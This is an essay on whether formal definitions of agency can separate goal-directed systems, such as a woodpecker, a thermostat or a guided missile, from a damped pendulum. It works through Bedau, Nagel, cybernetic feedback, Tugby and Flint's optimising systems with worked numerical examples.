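# Agents and pendulums: can a formal definition of agency separate goal-directed systems from mere dynamical systems?

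## The pendulum and the tests it passes

Agency is a system's capacity to steer events towards a goal. Since the 1940s, philosophers, biologists and engineers have tried to define it without appeal to minds or hidden purposes, so that one definition would cover a bird, a bodily organ and a guided missile. The philosopher Mark Bedau illustrates the main difficulty with two cases in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed, and a pendulum returning to rest is not. People easily tell the two apart, but defining the difference is much harder, because the pendulum also repeatedly reaches the same end from different starts and despite interference.

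A definition of agency that included the pendulum would also include many other systems. A marble settling in a bowl and a cup of tea cooling to room temperature both reach a steady state and return to it after a disturbance. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who defended a definition of this general kind, conceded that if goal-directedness applied to nearly every process, the concept would differentiate nothing and would be superfluous. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, raises the same concern about any account on which a system is an agent whenever an observer can find a state it prefers. Bedau adds a less obvious problem. If the state a system keeps returning to is by definition its goal, then a defective system has the wrong goal. A faulty thermostat that held a house at 12 degrees would count as achieving its goal of 12 degrees.

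### States, attractors and policies

A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule that determines how the state changes over time. A pendulum's state consists of its angle from the vertical and its angular velocity (how fast that angle is changing). Both are needed because a pendulum hanging still and one swinging through its lowest point have the same angle but will move differently.

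An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end up there. For a pendulum with friction, the attractor is hanging straight down at rest, and the basin includes nearly every starting state. The pendulum can also stay at rest exactly upright, but the slightest nudge makes it fall. Bedau calls anything that tends towards a steady state, with or without a goal, an equilibrium system.

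A policy is the rule that determines a system's outputs from what it has sensed. Tedrake (2024), in the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*, gives the example of a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, where the motor's torque (turning force) depends on the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. If the motor supplies twice the torque of gravity in the opposite direction, the pendulum behaves as though gravity pointed upwards, and friction brings it to rest upright. A weaker motor can still get the bob to the top, but only by swinging it back and forth to build up energy, which means driving it away from the top part of the time.

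Such a motor works by closed-loop feedback, in which its output changes what it senses, which in turn changes its output. The Caltech textbook on feedback defines feedback more broadly, as any connection of two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists and decision theorists describe an agent as choosing whatever maximizes that number.

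### The damped pendulum in numbers

Take a bob of mass m on a light rod of length l, with gravity g pulling it down and friction of strength b slowing it. Tedrake's equation of motion, rearranged, is

m l² × angular acceleration = −m g l × sin(angle) − b × angular velocity.

For a 1 kilogram bob on a 1 metre rod, with b set to 1 in the matching units, and for swings small enough that the sine of the angle is close to the angle itself in radians, this becomes

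acceleration = −9.8 × angle − 1 × angular velocity.

At 20 degrees the approximation is off by about 2 per cent. The first term pulls the bob back towards the vertical, more strongly the further out it is. The second term opposes the bob's motion.

The solution is a wave inside a shrinking envelope, and the University of Szeged's *Underdamped oscillations* gives the general formula. With these numbers the envelope shrinks as e^(−t/2), with t in seconds, and one full swing there and back takes about 2.03 seconds. If someone releases the bob from rest at 20 degrees, the envelope falls below 1 degree when t is twice the natural logarithm of 20, or about 6 seconds. The turning points, where the bob stops briefly before swinging back, are as follows.

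| Time (seconds) | Angle (degrees) | Energy above rest (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | −12 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 7.2 | 0.078 |
| 3.0 | −4.4 | 0.028 |
| 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.010 |
| 5.1 | −1.6 | 0.0037 |
| 6.1 | 0.95 | 0.0013 |

A push only restarts the decay. Suppose the pendulum has come to rest and a gust sets the bob moving at 1 metre per second. The new envelope starts at about 18.5 degrees and after 5.8 seconds drops below 1 degree. The push changes the system's state, and the same equation determines the motion from there, regardless of what came before.

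The last column of the table falls at every step, and it has to. The energy of the pendulum is the sum of a part due to motion and a part due to height, and Tedrake differentiates it to show that

rate of change of energy = −b × (angular velocity)².

A square is never negative, so the energy can never rise. It falls whenever the bob is moving and holds steady only for an instant at each turning point. Since the energy is also lowest when the pendulum hangs at rest, the pendulum must end up in that state unless it stops perfectly balanced at the top. This argument doesn't require solving the equation of motion. Control engineers apply it to far more complicated systems by looking for another quantity that only decreases, called a Lyapunov function.

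This already sounds like a description of something with an aim. The pendulum "minimises" its energy in the sense that the energy falls until it can fall no further. Tedrake points out a formal connection with optimal control, the theory of choosing the best possible policy. Its central quantity is the cost-to-go, the total cost still to come if the controller acts as well as it can from now on. Along the best path, the cost-to-go falls at exactly the rate at which the system incurs cost, so it can often serve as a Lyapunov function. If the heat lost to friction counts as the cost, the pendulum's energy above rest also equals the total cost still to come. But a cost-to-go is a minimum over the actions a controller could take, and an unpowered pendulum has no alternative actions to minimise over.

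### Plasticity, persistence and two further tests

The two classic tests for a goal come from the period when heat-seeking missiles and speed governors had begun to behave in ways people were used to seeing only in animals. Tugby (2024) states both clearly in *The property of goal-directedness*. One test is plasticity, which a system has with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or along different causal paths. A falcon shows plasticity when it reaches its prey from wherever in the field it starts. The pendulum also shows plasticity, because when released at 5, 10 or 20 degrees on either side, it settles to within 1 degree of vertical in roughly 3.2, 4.6 or 6 seconds respectively.

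A persistent system compensates for disturbances, within some range, and so stays on course for the outcome. Nagel's favourite example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys and muscles adjust how fast they remove and add water. Bedau restates the test in terms of forces, so that whatever deflects the system eventually meets an equal and opposite restoring force. In the pendulum, gravity supplies that force. It always pulls the bob back towards the middle, and almost twice as hard at 20 degrees as at 10.

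The test's appeal was that it used only causal language, and in those terms the pendulum's restoring force did change after the gust, by about the right amount and in the right direction. One might object that the pendulum compensates for nothing, since the rod and gravity act just as they did before the gust. But anyone who objects on these grounds needs to explain what "compensate" means beyond such a causal change.

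Bedau extends the verdict to a frictionless pendulum, whose steady state is an endless regular swing. That case is weaker than he allows, and it is the damped pendulum that poses a problem. Without friction the energy stays constant, so after a push the bob swings wider or narrower and never returns to its old cycle.

A third test is whether a system moves into a small target set from a much larger set of starting states. The pendulum does well on this test, by a measure that does not depend on the small-angle approximation. With the friction used above, the area of any patch of states on a chart of angle against angular velocity shrinks as e^(−t) as those states evolve. The area falls to about a four-hundredth of its original size after 6 seconds and about two billionths after 20 seconds. Without friction, it would not shrink.

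The remaining test is whether the system behaves so as to maximise some utility function. Minus the energy is an obvious candidate, since it rises whenever the pendulum moves and ends at its highest possible value. The pendulum does less well if the supposed aim is to come to rest quickly. UCF's *15 Oscillations* explains that there is a critical amount of damping at which an oscillator settles as fast as possible without swinging past the middle. For this pendulum the critical value of b is about 6.3, so a pendulum with b = 1 is poorly designed for that aim. It still passes the test, because any utility function is allowed and an observer can always choose one that fits the behaviour. For example, a function could give 1 to the exact path the pendulum takes and 0 to every other path, and a proof extends this sort of construction to any deterministic system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel,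 Barreto and colleagues, 2025) notes an even simpler version from machine learning, in which a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

The pendulum passes all four tests, and some real agents do worse. Tugby discusses a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse ever emerges. The cat reaches no outcome against which to measure plasticity or persistence. The natural repair, asking what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, doesn't isolate its goal, because the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and cream is not why it is crouching. Nor does the repair exclude the pendulum, which would also have returned to rest if a gust had disturbed it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, makes a related complaint about people, who often drop a goal at the first setback and take up another. He judges that no definition based on a system's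 organisation has managed to exclude the marble in the bowl while also identifying which goal a process has and explaining how a process can aim at something it never reaches.

### The thermostat

The thermostat falls between the woodpecker and the pendulum, and people disagree more about whether it is an agent. It has a sensor, a heater and a set point, which is the value a controller is set to hold. Most household thermostats only switch the heater on and off, but the arithmetic is easier for one that increases the heat as the room gets colder.

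Suppose heat loss lowers a room's temperature each hour by a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and a heater set to 20 degrees raises it each hour by nine tenths of the difference between the room and the setting. When it is 0 degrees outside, the two effects balance at 18 degrees. If the outside temperature drops to −10, the room settles at 17. Without the heater, it would settle at −10.

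The thermostat therefore passes the pendulum's tests, and for a similar reason. The gap between the room's temperature and its resting temperature shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, as does the angle of a pendulum in a very thick fluid when the swing is small. The mechanisms differ, though. The thermostat measures one thing and acts through another, it burns fuel to do so, and turning a dial changes its resting point.

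Whether any of that amounts to a goal is disputed. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from the Brussels research group CLEA, lists thermostats alongside hearts and the immune cells that chase invaders. On what Nagel called the intentional view, the model for all goal-directed behaviour is a conscious agent with a mental representation of what it wants, and a thermostat has neither consciousness nor mental representations. Abel and colleagues take up Daniel Dennett's problem of finding a single principle to determine whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has a goal. They also point out that a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of 20 degrees" perfectly well.

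### The main answers

Cybernetic writers and Nagel tried to distinguish goal-directed systems by their organisation, either by feedback or by the independence of the variables that govern them. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that goal-directedness may lie on a continuum, with the ball in a bowl on the same scale as living things. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) treats a goal as an attractor of a system that stays far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which includes a living body but not a pendulum at rest. Bedau's own answer is that the pendulum's return to rest need not be good for anything or anyone. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes a causal view, on which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions had different effects. Dennett asks whether it is useful to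 predict the system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, an approach he calls the intentional stance. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto processes that have little else in common. Abel and colleagues hold that whether a system is an agent can be judged only relative to a chosen frame of reference, which includes where the system's boundary lies and what counts as pursuing a goal.

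## Feedback, independent variables and Bedau's pendulums

### Behaviour steered by the remaining error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) was one of the starting points of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying any object through its inputs and outputs alone, ignoring its materials and internal organisation. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. By this definition a pendulum behaves just as much as a woodpecker does, so any distinction between them has to come from how their behaviour is classified.

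Their first division is between active and passive behaviour. An active object supplies the energy for what it does. A passive object either gets all its energy from whatever has just acted on it, like a thrown stone, or controls energy that stays outside it, like a soaring bird. Only active behaviour can be purposeful on this scheme. This excludes the pendulum, since a resting pendulum that starts to swing in a gust gets all its energy from the gust. Unfortunately, it also excludes a hawk soaring over a field in search of mice, and it counts the cup of tea as active, since the tea warms the air with its own stored heat.

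Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They conceded that the phrase is vague, and defended the idea by appeal to voluntary action. Someone who drinks from a glass chooses to drink, and does not command each muscle separately. They thought that only some machines have a purpose of their own. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final position, and a gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, because pursuing the target is part of how it works. The goal need not be the one its designer had in mind. Rosenblueth and Wiener later pointed out that a weapon could turn out to pursue victims whom nobody meant it to kill.

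Negative feedback distinguishes the torpedo, by which Rosenblueth and colleagues meant control by the margin of error between an object's present state and its goal. Signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot. If a torpedo's microphones pick up the target's engine 10 degrees to the right, the rudder turns the torpedo right and eases off as the error shrinks. Scientists had distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Here the cause is a signal from the target's current position, and the whole process can be deterministic. A snake's strike at a frog is also purposeful, but it ends before a signal from the eye could reach the muscles and correct it, so Rosenblueth and colleagues classed it separately, as behavior without continuous feedback.

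The account is strongest on failure. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but misses it because its feedback is so poorly damped that each correction overshoots further than the last. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something similar when they lift a glass of water and spill it. The machine does worse than a pendulum on the tests of plasticity and persistence, since it never reaches its target. It still counts as purposeful, because purpose depends on how the error governs the movement, whether or not the movement succeeds.

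But the pendulum's motion also depends on the margin of error, since gravity pulls the bob back harder the further out it is. Tugby, in *Teleology*, says a pendulum is clearly not a feedback mechanism, which needs something like a sensor whose readings adjust the output. But a sensor is part of an object's internal structure, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to ignore. Two of the three may have been willing to count the pendulum as goal-directed. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener, writing in 1950, seemed happy to treat a magnetic compass that way, and a compass needle obeys the same equation as a damped pendulum, with the earth's magnetic field in place of gravity.

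Alex Flint's *Feedback is central to agency* gives a later version of the idea, in which an agent is a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of its own behaviour, so that the larger system around it moves towards a target configuration in a wide variety of environments. The variety matters because an engineer who knew the exact route and had an empty road could program every turn into a car in advance, and the car would arrive without feedback. Once there is other traffic, the car needs sensors and a rule for responding to them. A thermostat is adaptive in this sense. Self-driving cars add a second loop, in which the software simulates many possible plans, picks one, and searches again as the traffic changes. Flint warns against treating that inner search as the mark of sophistication. A tree doesn't search this way, as far as anyone knows, but it regrows lost limbs and adapts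 its roots when the water source moves.

Requiring success in many environments counts against the pendulum, but an ordinary thermostat does only slightly better by this standard. If the wind pushes sideways on a 1 kilogram bob with a steady force of 1 newton, the bob hangs nearly 6 degrees off the vertical for as long as the wind blows, and nothing in the pendulum removes the error. The simple thermostat described earlier has the same fault, since the room settled a degree lower when the weather turned colder. Engineers remove such errors with controllers that respond to the accumulated error as well as the present one, such as the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers that Flint lists among adaptive systems.

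### Nagel's repair

In the early 1950s, the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite tried to identify goal-directedness from patterns of behaviour. Braithwaite's version of plasticity concerned the range of environmental conditions from which a system still reaches its goal. Sommerhoff defined adaptation partly by what a system would have done in different circumstances. He wanted one account to cover people, organisms too simple to have intentions, and machines.

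Nagel developed these ideas into a formal definition, which Tugby sets out. It describes a system's state at any moment as a list of values, one for each part. A primary variation is a change in one value that would take the system out of its goal state, G, if the others stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" towards G if, for every primary variation within some range, the other values change so as to keep it in G or bring it back. When a mammal drinks, the extra water in its blood is a primary variation, and the kidneys and muscles compensate for it. The wider the range of variations a system can compensate for, the more directively organised it is.

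Nothing in this definition requires a signal or a sensor, so the pendulum satisfies it. The philosopher Richard Taylor had already used a pendulum against the cybernetic account in 1950. Nagel repaired the definition by adding a requirement from Sommerhoff that the variables governing a system be independent, or "orthogonal". At any given moment, and within certain limits, each variable's value must be compatible with any value of the others. A pendulum fails this test because gravity and geometry fix the pull on its bob at each angle. For a 1 kilogram bob 20 degrees from vertical, the pull must be 3.4 newtons. But no law of nature prevents a kidney from working slowly while the blood contains too much water. The kidney speeds up because of how the parts of the body are connected. Okasha finds the requirement somewhat obscure but sees that it is meant to exclude processes that simply follow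 from physical law.

Nagel's example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. As it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage from them partly closes the steam valve. Nagel observed that if someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no known law of nature connects the two without the linkage. He added that if the connection were itself a law of nature, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed.

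The word "known" is a problem because it makes independence relative to the current state of science. Patrick Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* that Nagel accepted this. In 1961, Nagel had already noted that people before Newton regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each was heading for its natural place, and that better physics led later scientists to reclassify them. He thought it an open question whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis. On his condition, a discovery in physics could make a system stop being goal-directed without changing anything in the system. That might be acceptable in a rule for using the word "goal-directed", but it is harder to accept in an account of how a woodpecker differs from a pendulum.

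### Six readings of the repair

Bedau's complaint is different. He objects that Nagel never makes clear which variables have to be independent. Nagel could mean that all the variables affecting the system must be independent of each other, that only the ones restoring it must be, or that the ones deflecting it must be independent of the ones restoring it. Bedau works through six readings and rejects them all.

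| Condition | What a goal-directed system must have | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | At least two independent variables governing it | Admits too much |
| S2 | At least two independent restoring forces | Admits too much |
| S3 | At least two restoring variables that are independent but coordinated | Admits too much and excludes too much |
| S4 | Deflecting variables that are independent of restoring variables | Excludes too much |
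| S5 | The same independence as in S4, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | Admits too much |
| S6 | A causal connection between deflecting and restoring variables that is not simple and direct | Admits too much |

Bedau objects to S1 with the example of a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band. The band's length changes with the local temperature, which can't be worked out from gravity alone, so two independent variables govern the swing. A pendulum hanging from a balloon has altitude as a second variable, because gravity weakens as the balloon rises (by about 0.3 per cent at 10 kilometres). Both pendulums settle to rest like any other. Changes in air resistance affect most real pendulums, so S1 excludes only idealised ones, and perhaps not even those. A pendulum at a given angle can have any angular velocity, so the angle and angular velocity that make up its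 state already look like independent variables.

The rubber band and the balloon do nothing to bring the bob back, which suggests counting only restoring forces, as S2 does. The system that regulates water in the blood has two, the kidneys and the muscles. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two, gravity and magnetism, and adding the magnet does not give it a goal. S2 may also exclude systems that should count, though Bedau does not raise this. The Watt governor, Nagel's own example, restores the engine's speed only by adjusting the steam, so on a strict count it would fail.

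Perhaps the magnetic pendulum lacks a goal because gravity and magnetism do not work together. S3 therefore adds a coordination requirement, which excludes the magnetic pendulum but also the kidneys and muscles. The kidneys and muscles each respond directly to the water in the blood, not to each other, much as gravity and the magnet act separately on the bob. Bedau adds that some complex equilibrium systems without goals would satisfy S3, but he leaves the argument for this to another paper, *Naturalism and Teleology*.

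S4 requires what disturbs a system to be independent of what restores it. All the pendulums fail this condition, as they should, because the bob's displacement determines the restoring force. Bedau instead explains the failure by describing the disturbing and restoring forces as equal and opposite at each moment, which cannot be right, since a displaced bob would then never accelerate back towards the middle. But healthy kidneys fail S4 too. If a system compensates for disturbances, its response has to depend on them, and persistence consists in that dependence. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had criticised Nagel on this point.

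S5 comes from Nagel's reply to Woodfield. It allows deflecting and restoring variables to depend on each other, as long as the dependence comes from the system's arrangement and not merely from background laws of nature. The unhitched governor illustrates the distinction. Bedau answers with a marble in a bowl. If the bowl is shattered or its sides are sliced off, the marble no longer rolls back when disturbed. Its return therefore depended on the bowl's structure as well as on the laws of motion, so the marble in its intact bowl passes S5.

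This shows that arrangement matters to the marble as well as to the engine, but in a different way. After an engineer disconnects the governor, the engine still has a speed and the arms still have a spread, but the two are no longer linked. Shattering the bowl removes the restoring force and leaves no two varying quantities that could be independent of each other. Nagel could therefore tighten his condition by requiring that both variables still exist after the disconnection and can vary independently. That would exclude the marble and also the simple pendulum, since cutting the rod leaves nothing to pull the bob towards the middle.

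However, the tighter condition has its own counterexample in two identical water tanks connected by a pipe near the bottom, with equal levels as the goal state. Pouring water into one tank is a primary variation in Nagel's sense, and the level in the other rises until the two match. If someone closes the pipe, any level in one tank is compatible with any level in the other. Only an arrangement of parts connects the levels, as in the steam engine, yet hardly anyone would say that the tanks have a goal. Bedau is right to reject S5, although the shattered bowl is not a good enough reason.

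Unlike the tanks, the steam engine uses a small movement of the governor's arms to control a much larger supply of energy from the boiler. In the tanks, the difference between the levels itself drives the flow that removes it, just as the height of a raised bob drives its return. Rosenblueth and colleagues were close to this distinction when they combined active behaviour with control by signals, but none of the six conditions includes it.

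S6 comes nearest, by requiring that the connection between disturbance and response not be simple and direct. Bedau attributes the idea to the philosopher Robert Van Gulick and answers it by describing an elaborate pendulum. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and this whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another. The apparatus is in a gravity-free chamber, and a generator at a waterfall far outside powers the electromagnet. The temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are complex and remote, but the pendulum still has no goal.

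However, the added complexity is outside the feedback loop. Moving the bob has no effect on the waterfall or the traffic. They influence the magnet's strength and the band's length, but when the bob moves off centre, the magnet still pulls on it directly. In a real counterexample to S6, the bob's displacement would have to act on the restoring force through the long chain. For example, a camera could track the bob while a computer on the far side of the bridge adjusted the magnet's current in response. But that device would be a position controller, and anyone who thinks a thermostat has a goal would probably think this device has one too. The Golden Gate pendulum seems so obviously goalless partly because its extra machinery isn't part of the loop.

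Bedau admits that it is not completely clear what "simple and direct" means in S6. The condition may also exclude too much, including basic thermostats. In these, a metal strip bends with the temperature and works a switch, and few causal connections are more direct than that.

### Whether six failures rule out a seventh attempt

Bedau concludes in general that a system's internal causal workings do not determine whether it is goal-directed, and proposes that what the pendulum lacks is value to someone or something. His six failed repairs cannot establish this, because he adds each condition separately to plasticity and persistence and does not test combinations. He also sets aside accounts based on internal feedback in a footnote, saying only that analogous conclusions apply to them. But his examples bear least on those accounts, because none of his pendulums has a sensor.

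Tugby treats feedback and Nagel's independence as complementary conditions. It is hard to think of a negative feedback system in which a law of nature links the controlling variables, so feedback may be one mechanism that produces the independence Nagel wanted. The connected tanks suggest that feedback is the stricter condition, at least if it requires a sensor. Anyone defending the cybernetic account would do better to start with feedback than with another reading of "independent". They would then have to say what a sensor is without assuming that its purpose is to sense, and explain why a motor-driven arm that moves exactly like a pendulum should count differently.

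Bedau's generalisation also has a gap. Adding a magnet or a balloon to a pendulum does not give it a goal, and he infers that making the causal connections more complex never would. By similar reasoning, no number of grains of sand could make a heap. An engineer could in principle turn a pendulum into a guided missile by adding and replacing parts one at a time, and Bedau accepts that a guided missile is goal-directed. The system therefore becomes goal-directed along the way, even if no single part makes the difference. Bedau claims to have a general argument against any possible condition of this type, but it is in *Naturalism and Teleology*, and the pendulum examples alone do not establish its conclusion.

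Both sides rely on shared judgements about which systems have goals, but Okasha doubts that these judgements deserve so much trust. Nagel and most others in the debate took the clear cases as data and assumed that goal-directedness is a natural kind, meaning a real grouping in nature rather than one people project onto it. But biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term, and they use it less than one might expect. If the clear cases have no common property, no formula will fit them all, and the failure of S1 to S6 would be evidence more about how people classify systems than about pendulums.

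Bedau considers a related solution, that an equilibrium system has a goal only if people take an appropriate interest in the state it maintains. He objects that goals would then depend on the existence of humans. There are probably undiscovered organisms whose goals nobody cares about, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal. These are good objections to making goals depend on anyone's actual interest. They have less force against Okasha's doubt, since they rely on the judgements he questions.

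### Goals compared with fragility

The feedback account also has difficulty with goals that do not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues relied on signals from the goal, but a scientist may search for a chemical element that does not exist and so cannot send signals. The philosopher Fred Adams suggested that the signal comes from a representation of the goal inside the system, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby finds it hard to believe that a thermostat literally represents anything to itself. The main alternative is to define a goal by what the system would do in other circumstances, the approach that had difficulty with the cat at the mousehole.

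Tugby compares that approach with attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. On the simplest definition, something has a disposition if it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A live wire is one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, an "electro-fink", that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until then, yet touching it would produce no current. The same problem arises for goals. A cat may be waiting for a mouse even though its owner would distract it with salmon as soon as a mouse appeared.

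David Lewis tried to save the definition by requiring that the object keep the relevant internal properties for long enough to respond. The cat's psychological state, for example, would have to stay fixed. But interference can also come from outside the object. A uranium pile has a disposition to undergo a chain reaction above a critical mass, and boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without altering the uranium. In Tugby's parallel case, a bird of prey aims to kill, but unusual shadows disorient it, so it only wounds its victims. The definition can also attribute a disposition to an object that lacks it. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would break if struck, because someone nearby hates the sound so much that he would tear it apart.

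The definition could exclude obstacles, as Woodfield proposed on behalf of the theories he was criticising, but a complete list of possible obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition becomes trivial, since any outcome will occur unless something prevents it. Specifying ideal conditions does not help either. Tugby imagines a dog pawing at a door to get out of a cave. If the door opened onto a deep freeze, the dog might decide to stay inside. We can dismiss the cold as a non-ideal condition only if we already know that the dog's goal was to get out.

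Tugby does not claim to have shown that no satisfactory definition exists, and the comparison with fragility supports this caution. Philosophers have been finding counterexamples to definitions of fragility for decades, but nobody concludes that glasses are not fragile, or that their fragility has nothing to do with their physical structure. Likewise, the lack of an exception-free definition is weak evidence that having a goal does not depend on a system's organisation.

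Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain complex systems, one that explains what they would do in other circumstances but cannot be reduced to that behaviour. This accounts for failure, because a power can exist without ever producing its result. A missile that always misses still has the power to hit its target. The pendulum is harder to exclude. A bob held at 20 degrees has the power to return to rest whether or not anyone lets go, and that power is plastic and persistent in the ways already described. Tugby leaves open how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as goal-directed, and accepts that with a low threshold most or even all powers might qualify.

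## The view that a pendulum is a weak optimiser and agency a matter of degree

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint avoids Tugby's problem of where to set a threshold by counting simple systems as optimisers and comparing systems by degree. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction towards a much smaller set of target states, and that keeps doing so after disturbances. He notes that this is very close to a dynamical system with one or more attractors.

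The system has to include whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on, so Flint considers a building site together with its builders. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back, and the finished house still matches the plan.

A short program that finds the square root of two also qualifies. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly adjusts it by a small step to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while it is running, the next steps correct it, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The basin does not include every starting number, although Flint says that any will do. With his step size, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 30 leads to ever larger numbers. A guess of exactly 0 stays at 0, like a pendulum balanced upright.

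### The ball, the robot and the bottle cap

Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone changes its position or speed on the way. (Heylighen, by contrast, excludes the ball in a bowl.) Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but the robot can lift it over. Flint imagines a series of systems between these two, each able to cope with more kinds of disturbance than the last, and concludes that optimisation comes in degrees.

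A tree also qualifies, since it grows towards full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. A satellite does not, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after being knocked into a new one.

The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and Filan gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan used it to criticise definitions on which a thing optimises for a goal if the world scores higher on that goal than it would if the thing were absent or randomly scrambled. A cap keeps water in a bottle and a scrambled cap would not, so the cap counts as an optimiser under these definitions. The capped bottle does not meet Flint's definition. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is as large as the basin, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return.

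Filan later realised that the definitions he was criticising also exclude some real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), he adapted a thought experiment from the debate about moral responsibility, in which a person would have done the same thing whatever she decided. Similarly, if a backup thermostat would take over as soon as the working one failed, removing the working one would leave the room just as warm, so these definitions would not count the working one as an optimiser. Flint's definition avoids this problem because it applies to the whole house and does not depend on what would happen if one part were removed.

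### The pendulum with and without friction

The damped pendulum is an optimising system by this definition, with hanging at rest as its target. A reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system must still head for its target after any push that leaves it inside its basin.

Without friction, the answer depends on the choice of target set:

- If the target is hanging at rest, the pendulum fails, because it never gets there unless it starts there.
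- If the target is one particular swing, such as 20 degrees to each side, the pendulum fails in the same way as the satellite.
- If the target is any swing of 20 degrees or less, the pendulum resembles the capped bottle. It stays in the target set if it starts there, and never enters from outside.
- If the target is being within 1 degree of the vertical, the pendulum passes through it twice in every full swing, from nearly any start and after nearly any push.

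Flint's original verdict on the satellite is right, but he later contradicts it by giving the satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. An orbit without drag is not a limit cycle, for the same reason that a frictionless swing is not.

Whether the last target on the list counts depends on whether the system has to stay in it. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, distinguish achieving a property (having it at some moment) from fixing it (having it at every moment from some point on). Their definition of robustness requires only achieving the property, so the frictionless pendulum would pass. They also explain how to make the two conditions equivalent by adding to the target set every state that its members lead to. For the frictionless pendulum, this adds nearly every state, because nearly every path goes through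 the middle. The target is then no longer small, so the pendulum fails.

The pendulum converges only because friction moves its energy into the air and the pivot. Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system can never turn into the same state. One part of the system can converge only if the uncertainty it loses moves to another part. In 20 seconds, the damped pendulum loses about 29 bits of uncertainty about its angle and angular velocity. If it started at 20 degrees, it releases 0.6 joules of heat, which at room temperature adds about 200 billion billion bits of uncertainty about the surrounding molecules.

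### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimising systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can undergo, and how large they can be, without changing where it ends up. Duality is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is acted on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target without making it worse at optimising. Flint applies these measures to a ball and a robot, and the table extends them to the pendulum and the thermostat.

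| | Damped pendulum | Thermostat | Robot moving a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Recovers from any push to the bob, but stops short if a ledge is in the way | Corrects most of the effect of the weather, but a lamp beside the sensor misleads it | Gets round many obstacles, but one wrong bit in its code can disable it |
| Duality | Low | High | High |
| Retargetability | None | High if it stores its setting as a number | High |

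Robustness does not clearly rank the three. The pendulum would still come to rest with a heavier bob, a longer rod or the Moon's weaker gravity. Flint accepts that adding a robot to the valley also adds weaknesses, since few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling to the bottom but many would break a computer. The robot is more robust overall only if coping with barriers matters more than surviving damaged circuits, and the definition includes no rule for weighing the two.

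Duality seems to measure something other than agency. A tree has very little duality, because no separate part of it does the optimising. Even its DNA is copied in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree. A thermostat therefore has more duality than a tree, although Flint thinks no machine gathers resources as flexibly as a tree or recovers as well from being cut down. Giving a robot spare computers that could take over from one another would make it less fragile, and so less like Flint's typical dualistic system, without making it less of an agent.

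The pendulum differs most clearly from the other two in retargetability. Suppose a digital thermostat stores its setting of 20 degrees as the binary number 10100. Changing one bit gives 11100, which is 28. With the heater described earlier and an outside temperature of 0 degrees, the room then settles at 25.2 degrees instead of 18. No comparably small change would make an ordinary pendulum come to rest somewhere else. Flint suggests that such changes may point to a concept similar to agency.

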